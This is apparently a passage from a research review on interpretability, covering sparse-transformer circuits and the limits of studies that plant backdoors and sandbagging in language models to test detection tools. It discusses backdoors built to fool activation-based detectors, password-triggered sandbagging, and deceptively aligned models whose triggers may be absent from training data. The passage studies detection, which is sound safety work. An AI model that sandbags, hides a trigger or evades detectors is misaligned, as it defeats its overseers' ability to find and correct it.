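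The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which kind of mark opened it. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the quotation. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuits for the tasks they studied, performance on those tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

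Another circuit counts how deeply one list is nested inside another by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers used this explanation to predict that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. Tests confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. ARC wants to use explanations in this way, to predict failures on inputs that nobody has tried, but on a much larger scale.

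Finding a backdoor this way would be harder, because the researchers located each task's circuit using examples of the task, and a defender has no examples of an unknown trigger. It might still be possible for the simplest circuits. The components that handle quotation marks have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone could plausibly trace them all, while those involved in counting brackets have well over 1,000. Sparsity also does not protect against a determined attacker. The gates in a Boolean circuit have at most two inputs each, so the obfuscated circuits in Theorem 5.5 are already sparse.

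The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, but they hope to build readable ones up to about the level of GPT-3. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a quotation and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

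*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The developer has to accept a weaker model in return, whereas ARC hopes to explain ordinary networks while keeping their performance.

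### The limits of planted behaviours

None of the planted behaviours in these experiments was obfuscated in the cryptographic sense. The "obfuscated" backdoor that Lyons Keenan and colleagues detected was built to fool detectors based on activations, and a different kind of detector could still find it from other evidence. High scores on planted backdoors are therefore compatible with Theorem 5.5, and they provide little evidence about how a training record would help against an attacker like the one in its proof.

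The planted behaviours also did not come from a capable model pursuing its own plan. Researchers had trained Johnston's models to react to a name and the sandbagging models to react to a password. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch, since it might write down its reasoning. It might also be harder to catch if it adapted to the investigation.

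Training data probably looks more useful in these studies than it would be against deceptive alignment. Egler's agents and Lamerton and Roger's monitor searched datasets designed to produce the bad behaviour. A deceptively aligned model's trigger might appear nowhere in its training data. But no study has tried to build an explanation from the weights at every training step, so the experiments may underestimate what a full training record could offer.

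Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods produces the best imitation of a future model with hidden aims, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. Researchers still need to plant behaviours so that they know what there is to find. In the comparison of Gemini releases, researchers could confirm the differences they found but could not count the ones they missed.
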